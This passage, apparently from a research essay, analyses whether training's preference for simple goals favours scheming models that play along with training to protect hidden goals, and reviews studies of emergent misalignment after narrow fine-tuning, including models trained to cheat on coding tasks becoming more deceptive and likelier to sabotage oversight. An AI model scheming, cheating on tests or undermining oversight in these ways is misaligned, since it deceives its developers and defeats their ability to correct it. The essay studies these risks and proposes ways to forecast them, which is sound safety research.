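Belrose and Pope also think that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Networks favour low-frequency functions, whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. But whether a sign is subtle depends on how one measures changes in the input. A few words in a log file showing that a test is over barely change the text, but they could greatly change the internal features of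 a model that has learned to track whether it is being tested. A bias toward smoothness over raw text is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for such a model to act on those words. One would need to know how smooth the model's behaviour is as a function of its learned representation.

### Naming a goal the model already understands

Step 5 of Hubinger's argument counts the full complexity of the intended goal against an aligned model. Carlsmith first estimates an upper limit on how many parameters that complexity could take up. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and it has at least 10,000 such concepts, then honesty takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer that could do without the concept would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

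But a schemer needs it, because to play along the schemer has to understand honesty, reward and the designers' wishes. Carlsmith credits *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) with the point that the complexity that matters is complexity given a good model of the world. This is conditional complexity, K(h | R), applied to goals. It applies even to re-writing simplicity, because a Python program can define honesty once, in the part that predicts how people behave, and call the same function from the part that plans.

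Hubinger calls this kind of reuse a *pointer*. The goal contains only an instruction like "go for that", not the concept itself. Carlsmith asks why a pointer to a complex concept should be more complex than a pointer to a simple one. The Japanese idea of wabi-sabi, an appreciation of the imperfect and impermanent, may be harder to learn than the idea of pleasure, but for someone who already has both ideas, pursuing wabi-sabi isn't clearly a more complex goal than pursuing pleasure.

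One possible reason is that the model stores its concepts in something like a numbered database, with simpler concepts first. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure is at location 15, which takes 4 bits to write, and wabi-sabi is at location 125,355, which takes 17. The simplicity argument then applies again on a smaller scale. If the intended goal is at location 12,634 and reward is at 35,364, naming them takes 14 and 16 bits, while a goal that could motivate scheming takes at most 7 if it is in the first hundred locations. Carlsmith considers this the best way to make the argument, as long as the database isn't taken too seriously.

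The pointer picture depends on the weights containing the concept, which they may not. Hubinger says that a schemer's weights need not specify what the designers want, because the model can work it out each time it runs. If training favoured a model with only basic knowledge of the world and strong powers of inference, the weights would contain no such concept to point at, and they would again have to specify the intended goal in full. That doesn't sound much like a large language model, which plausibly starts fine-tuning with concepts such as honesty and helpfulness already in place. A model like Luther could also point at "what the designers want" and work out the details as it runs.

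Hubinger replies that even this pointer is hard to get right. It might point to whatever a certain computer stores, whatever the nearest human says, or whatever the head of the company says. But selecting one candidate from a thousand equally accessible ones takes only 10 bits, so this difficulty widens the gap only a little. His objection is stronger if no stored concept matches the intended goal. A model may well have a concept of honesty, but it may not have one that matches thousands of pages of rules for its conduct.

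Hubinger and colleagues raise a version of this problem for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers reward a pretrained model for answers that people like. A prompt can describe a helpful assistant without storing the description in the weights, but fine-tuning has to store it there. A complicated description could take more bits than a simple goal that leads a schemer to infer the same behaviour.

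They are more hopeful about models trained only to predict text. According to Carlsmith, they argue that minimizing prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay objects that a goal's simplicity depends on the model's picture of the world, and that a close stand-in for reward might be just as simple in that picture. Otherwise the risk of scheming would depend heavily on how tidy the developers' rule for collecting web pages was, which the commenter finds very implausible.

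### What fifty bits are worth

To estimate how big a schemer's advantage could be, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, that could become goals. Each could have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest non-scheming goal has a pointer of about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith takes this as a sign that the differences are very small.

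The limit applies to the average length. A code that gives some concepts short names has to give others long ones, so an obscure goal could take 80 bits to specify. But the more important uncertainty is how strongly training disfavours a goal for each extra bit, which depends on why training favours simplicity.

Carlsmith is most persuaded by an explanation based on capacity. Parameters that the network doesn't use for its goal are free for other work, which raises its reward. On that explanation, saving 50 bits would make almost no difference. Suppose that doubling a model's size cuts its errors by 10%. Adding 50 parameters to a model with a trillion would then cut its errors by less than one part in 100 billion, and the random choice of training examples would have a much larger effect.

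The alternative is that simplicity acts as a *prior*, so that simple algorithms start out more probable whether or not their parameters are useful elsewhere. If each extra bit halves the probability, a 50-bit gap gives odds of 2^50 to 1, about a million billion to one, in favor of the simpler algorithm, regardless of the model's size. The same gap is negligible on the other explanation.

A weaker prior gives results in between. The table converts the gaps from Carlsmith's illustrations into odds under two priors, one that halves with every bit and one that halves every ten bits.

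| Gap in length | Odds if 1 bit halves the probability | Odds if 10 bits halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bits (7-bit pointer against 14-bit) | 128 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 13 bits (pleasure against wabi-sabi) | 8,192 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 50 bits | About 10^15 to 1 | 32 to 1 |

The odds also depend on how well the training data tells the goals apart. By the crossover formula, data cancels a 50-bit advantage after 50 / ΔD examples, where ΔD is the difference in bits per example. (Treating reward as evidence in this way is an idealization, though Hubinger and colleagues cite a result that comes close to justifying it when a penalty keeps the fine-tuned model near the pretrained one.)

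- **A goal that visibly fails.** Suppose an agent that wants to run right has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the coin once the designers move it. Each such level counts about 10 bits against that goal, so five of them cancel the advantage.
- **A goal that fails only in rare cases.** Suppose a simplified version of the designers' rules gives the wrong answer once in 100,000 cases. That is worth about 0.00018 bits per example, and cancelling 50 bits takes roughly 280,000 examples. If the simplified version were 5,000 bits shorter, it would take 28 million.
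- **A schemer that plays along perfectly.** ΔD is zero, and no amount of data helps.

The middle case resembles a warning in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that training may settle on a simplistic alternative to human values even when only the aligned solution fits all the data. The rare cases that count against the alternative may not be enough to prevent this.

The last case may be oversimplified. A schemer does extra reasoning on every task, and if this raises its loss by even 0.00001 bits per example, five million examples cancel a 50-bit simplicity advantage. So a prior strong enough to make 50 bits matter would also make tiny differences in performance matter. Carlsmith says in his reply to Belrose and Pope that he thinks the extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goals. By this calculation, he could be right even if simplicity acts as a strong prior.

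Some evidence supports the prior. Hubinger cites work that found gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as randomly sampling networks and keeping only those that fit the data. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), keeping a network's weights small, as standard training methods do, is already a very strong prior for short programs. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored good features despite having room for them, which also suggests a prior. But the networks in both Shah's work and the sampling experiments started from random weights. The prior that bears on goals is the one a large pretrained model brings to fine-tuning, and nobody has measured how many bits it takes to halve the probability of a goal there.

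### Hydrogen, gold coins and salience

If training selects very strongly for simple goals, and the path it takes doesn't matter, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the training was about. Carlsmith imagines a model that is trained to collect gold coins but ends up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, because that happens to be the simplest goal. He is sceptical of such predictions. Stories about schemers usually give them goals close to what they were trained on, such as getting gold things for all time.

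A schemer plays along with training to protect its goal. But if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a schemer whose goal isn't already the simplest will lose it anyway, so it has less reason to play along. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger replies that the model might still reason that it could turn out to be the kind training favours. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest would believe this.

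Someone could defend the simplicity argument by saying that training makes some concepts salient, and that salient concepts are easier to turn into goals. That fits Warstadt and colleagues' finding that a model had to learn that a feature mattered before it would rely on it. Carlsmith points out that salience also supports the opposing argument, because few things are more salient in training than the specified goal and reward.

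Suppose that pointing at hydrogen takes 10 bits and pointing at gold coins takes 25. Reinforcement learning then uses the concept of a gold coin in every episode, and its pointer shrinks to 5 bits. "Gold coins in this episode" and "gold coins for all time" are now both simpler to specify than hydrogen, unless describing the time span takes many bits. Because both goals use the same 5-bit pointer, the difference in simplicity between the intended goal and the schemer's goal depends only on the time limit, and the complexity of human values no longer affects it.

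It is hard to say whether a goal limited to the episode is shorter to describe than one with no time limit. Wanting coins in this episode requires some notion of an episode, which an unlimited desire for coins does not. Hubinger calls extending a goal into the long term a short and simple change. Pretraining might help make it so, since Hubinger and colleagues expect models that predict human writing to learn how people plan far ahead, and fine-tuning could reuse what they learned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also suggests that models have a bias toward robust, high-level representations, and that goals stated in terms of these would extend to longer horizons. If so, learned representations would make a schemer's goal shorter to describe, along with the intended one.

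None of these suggestions is quantified. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the emergence of undesirable long-term goals as the most uncertain of three factors behind deceptive alignment, and judges this pathway anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. Salience still makes some misaligned goals more likely than others. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, says that models often adopt a simpler proxy goal that correlates closely with reward. Such a proxy would be among the salient concepts, and it doesn't have to involve scheming.

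### Five forecasts for one model

Suppose a large language model is pretrained and then trained by reinforcement learning to write software, with reward for code that passes tests. It understands both reward and what its developers want. The different meanings of simplicity lead to different predictions about the goals it will acquire.

| What "simple" means | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Short code, with the goal written out in full | A schemer with the simplest long-term goal, with a lead that grows as the developers' wishes get more detailed |
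| Short code, given the concepts the model already has | A small gap in length, in favour of whichever goal has the shortest pointer, possibly reward or the intended goal |
| Few parameters, as a saving of capacity | No noticeable preference between goals, and even less in larger models |
| Few parameters, as a prior | A strong preference for the shortest pointer, unless the goals differ in performance |
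| High prior probability, by definition | No forecast until someone measures the probability independently |

The two kinds of simplicity lead to very different forecasts for kludges. Suppose the software model has picked up ten narrow aims, such as making tests pass and sounding confident, and that pointing at each takes 12 bits. The kludge takes 120 bits, while a single goal with an equally long pointer takes 12. If each bit halves the probability, the kludge should essentially never occur. If simplicity only saves capacity, 108 parameters make no difference, and a model that picks up the ten aims one by one early in training could easily keep them. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have a separate place for goals at all, and expect models to learn a collection of habits that people may or may not describe as a goal. If they are right, there is nowhere in the network for a pointer to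 go, and the lengths in these examples don't measure anything in it.

Carlsmith is also wary of the pointer picture, but he thinks people clearly act on goals they represent to themselves, as when someone buys a ticket because they want to go to New York. A model that plans at that level would have something a pointer could feed into, even if its goals were much messier than entries in a database.

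For a model this capable, the length of a goal's full description is the least plausible measure of simplicity for forecasting which goals it will acquire, because it counts again the complexity of concepts the model has already learned. Schemers also have their largest and most reliable simplicity advantage under this measure. Which of the remaining meanings of simplicity to use depends on how strongly real fine-tuning favors short pointers to those concepts.

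All five forecasts describe the model at the end of training. The follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post says the original left out how AI systems might change their own motivations through reflection and deliberation, which could be the dominant influence. It also predicts that motivations will evolve during deployment as systems gain memory and better ways to communicate with each other. A goal that spreads among deployed systems because they find it persuasive or useful need not have been the simplest one in training.

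## Forecasting how a fine-tuned model will generalize

Forecasts about a model's long-term goals are hard to check, but it is easier to check how a model generalizes from narrow fine-tuning. Researchers can train a model on examples that fit both a narrow rule and a broad one, then ask it questions where the two rules lead to different answers.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code whose answers contained security flaws. When they asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Another model graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for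 alignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues preregistered. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the eight were chosen afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer figure.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on flawed code caused little of it when Betley and colleagues presented the code as material for a security course. So the flawed code alone doesn't explain the misalignment, because what the code implies about its writer also matters.

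### The price of an exception

Suppose a pretrained model already represents malice as a general trait, having learned it by predicting text by and about malicious people. A broad rule only has to turn that trait up, while a narrow rule also has to include a condition, such as "only when writing code". If turning up the trait takes 40 bits and the condition takes another 25 (invented numbers), the narrow rule takes 65. Every training example involves code, so both rules fit the data equally well, and a preference for shorter rules favors the broad one.

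A sensible answer to a question about cooking would contradict the broad rule but not the narrow one. If each such answer reduces the broad rule's 25-bit lead by 0.5 bits, 50 of them eliminate it.

The weak point in this argument is that the model probably also has a concept of insecure code. The rule "write insecure code" needs no added condition, because it has no effect when the subject is something else, such as cooking. The model would learn the broad rule instead only if its concept of malice were easier to strengthen than its concept of insecure code, or predicted the training answers better, and the argument doesn't establish either.

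Some indirect evidence suggests that the broad rule takes less code to describe than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and others that found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects and got more broad misalignment than the variety of the data and the sum of the separate weight changes could explain. The code-length account predicts this, because a narrow rule would need a condition that covers all four subjects.

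### Characters learned in pretraining

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the trait inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on part of the model's pretraining data, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then compared how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. To find out which features mattered, they *steered* the model, meaning they added a feature's direction to its internal activity while it answered.

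The "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated the aligned from the misaligned models in every case examined.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues bears more directly on description length. Written answers carry a lot of information, so fine-tuning on them might teach a model a malicious character in detail. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each answer, yet rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers also made it broadly misaligned. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. However, they did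 not measure how much information the scores carried, and thousands of scores can carry a lot.

Later work supports the view that the characters come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web text about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, extracted from early pretraining checkpoints, still steered the finished model.

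Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a general account of these results, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character.

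In the strictest version of this account, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule. Suppose a malicious Assistant starts out at odds of 1 to 1,000, and each example of unrequested flawed code is twice as probable from a malicious character as from a well-meaning one. Ten examples make the two characters about equally likely, and 6,000 should make the malicious one almost certain. But after 6,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only a minority of questions. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence. Adding other candidates, such as a sarcastic character or one who is malicious only about code, could make it fit this result, though each addition makes the account harder to refute.

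They also argue that once a model can simulate characters, reusing that ability is a simple way to fit the later training data, so training probably favors it over building a new kind of agent from scratch. This argument applies representation-relative complexity to an assistant's whole personality, but again they don't measure that complexity.

Fine-tuning can change the Assistant's traits even when the training data doesn't show the Assistant doing anything. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant picked up some of the characters' traits. A forecaster who looked only at examples of the Assistant's own behaviour would miss this.

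### What a model's activity before fine-tuning predicts

Fine-tuned models misbehave more on some questions than on others, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether this variation is predictable. They gave test questions to 32-billion-parameter Qwen models before narrow fine-tuning and recorded the internal activity each question produced. They measured this activity along 150 random directions, then fitted a regression to predict the harmlessness score, from 0 to 100, that a judge model would give the answers after fine-tuning.

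The regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average. Activity in the pretrained model, before it had learned to act as an assistant, predicted the scores about as well as activity in the finished assistant.

But the regression must be fit to scores from the fine-tuned model, so a forecaster can't use it before fine-tuning. Given the model's answers to some questions, it predicts which others the model will answer badly, but not whether a dataset will teach the narrow rule or the broad one. Almost any model is also prone to give harmful answers to certain questions, and the regression may largely be detecting those questions.

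Zhang and colleagues then examined how fine-tuning shifted the activity each prompt produced. They used the 128 main directions of the shifts for training prompts to reconstruct the shifts for test questions. At the last word of the prompt, the reconstructed and true shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Shifts were easier to reconstruct for test questions that already resembled the training prompts before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this resemblance explained 84% of the variation in how well shifts could be reconstructed, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%.

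So the model's earlier representation does influence how far a change on one subject carries over to another. However, the activation tests used only risky financial advice and insecure code, and any fine-tuning might produce a similar overlap. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure description lengths, so two prompts could share directions because the broad rule is short or because a change of tone affects everything the model writes.

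Nadaf forecast how a 14-billion-parameter model would generalize, using no information about the outcome. For each dataset, Nadaf computed the first training step and how far it would shift the model toward misaligned answers on each test question. These estimates had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the model shifted on each question over the next 375 steps.

Even so, it mostly predicts which questions have answers that are easy to shift. The model's answers also moved toward misalignment after training on the security-course version, and the first training step on harmless chat shifted the model more than the first step on insecure code. In its free-form answers, the model was misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the security-course version, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found.

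Nadaf's other experiment is better evidence that the broad rule depends on something the model already has. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded the difference in its activity. Blocking the resulting directions in the model's activity during fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. The block also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. This would fit with the narrow behaviour being built from the same trait, but the block may also simply have made learning harder. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher on a single model.

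### Asking for the unwanted trait

*Inoculation prompting* changes how a model generalizes without changing the answers it trains on. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added to every training example an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction for testing. In one experiment, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

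They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment on all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Tan and colleagues explain that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model as a whole. Their explanation can easily be restated in terms of code lengths, though they didn't measure any. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flawed piece of code takes 10 bits to encode if the Assistant is helpful and 6 if it is malicious, and that those 6 bits describe details of the code.

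| Bits per answer | No instruction | Instruction asks for malice |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant helpful by default | 10 | 6 |
| Assistant malicious by default | 6 | 6 |
| Saved by changing the default | 4 | 0 |

Without the instruction, changing the default character saves 24,000 bits over 6,000 answers, far more than the 40 bits the change takes. With the instruction, the change saves nothing, but the model still saves bits by learning which flaws to write, so it still picks up the narrow behaviour. The security-course framing would work the same way, since a teacher has an innocent reason to ask for flawed code.

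If this is right, an instruction should work only if the model knows what it implies. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction worded much like an effective one, but without any mention of flawed code, didn't help. They also taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as asking for Spanish directly, whereas "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The training answers were the same in each case, but what the model already associated with a name changed what it learned from them. This is close to the test the code-length account needs, but nobody predicted the size of the effect from measured lengths.

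Bit-counting doesn't explain some of the method's limits. Some instructions at test time still brought out the misalignment, including some that didn't ask for it. Instructions that mentioned malice worked better than ones that mentioned only evil. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

### Model size and the course of training

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned one version of each of 12 open models on secure code and another on insecure code, using two random seeds. They then rated the alignment of each version's completions of 240 sentences on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the version trained on insecure code scored. Bold marks statistically significant differences.

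| Model | Parameters | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | **3.06** | **4.42** |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | **1.02** | **1.21** |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | **2.06** |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | **2.29** |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | **1.00** |

The other seven models showed no significant effect. Model size and the effect had a correlation of 0.67 across all the models, including GPT-4o, whose size is estimated at 200 billion parameters.

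The models come from different families with different training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that found a trend in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant. Other data can also strongly affect small models. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

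Representation-relative complexity doesn't predict whether a larger model will generalize more broadly or more narrowly. A larger model may represent malicious characters better, which would shorten the broad rule, but it may also represent "when writing code" better, which would shorten the condition in the narrow rule. The forecast depends on which rule shortens more.

The account has more trouble explaining when broad misalignment appears during training. If the broad rule is shorter and fits equally well, the model should adopt it from the start. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before broad misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while losing no more than 10% of the task.

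The trait may instead grow gradually from the start and become detectable only late. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if its score was not significantly worse, so a checkpoint with a small shift would still count as safe. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with as little as 5% bad data, but misalignment appeared in their tests only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Neither result shows which explanation is right, so a forecaster has to allow for both.

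Zhang and colleagues found that models with lower loss on their narrow training data were usually more misaligned outside it. Changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training hardly altered this relationship.

### Measuring in order

A forecaster with a model and a fine-tuning dataset could proceed as follows.

1. **List the rules that fit the data.** These should include the characters who might plausibly have produced it, as well as rules about the task itself.
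2. **Write questions on which the rules disagree, before training.** There should be hundreds. When Zhang and colleagues compared training runs on 24 questions, chance differences reached 17 points, and with 200 or more questions they fell to about 2 to 4.
3. **Look for each trait in the untouched model.** Contrasting descriptions of a speaker, as in Nadaf's experiment, can locate it, and steering can show whether it affects behaviour on other subjects.
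4. **Measure the length of each rule.** As with competing cues, this means computing the excess description length on data that only one rule fits. For the narrow rule, the data would combine flawed code with good answers on other subjects. For the broad rule, the answers would be harmful on every subject.
5. **Count the bits that the real dataset supplies.** Instructions in the prompts and good answers on other subjects can change the balance between the rules, as inoculation does.
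6. **Publish a prediction for a given number of training steps**, then run the fine-tuning with several seeds and keep the checkpoints.

Such a forecast could still fail if the list of rules leaves out the one the model learns. Few people would have thought to test for malice after training on tastes in music. The measured lengths may also be right on average but wrong for a particular run. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became significantly misaligned with one random seed but not the other.

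Test questions may miss harmful effects of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, which capable agents sometimes do without such training. The models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature was more active.

Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct, which would make the choice between characters the wrong thing to forecast. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by fine-tuning on harmful data while training the model to keep its other characters' responses unchanged. If the Assistant still became malicious, the shift wouldn't require such damage.

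Longer training may eventually weaken the method. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give models more chances to acquire goals that no character in the pretraining data has. There would then be nothing to measure in the third step, because the trait wouldn't exist until training created it.
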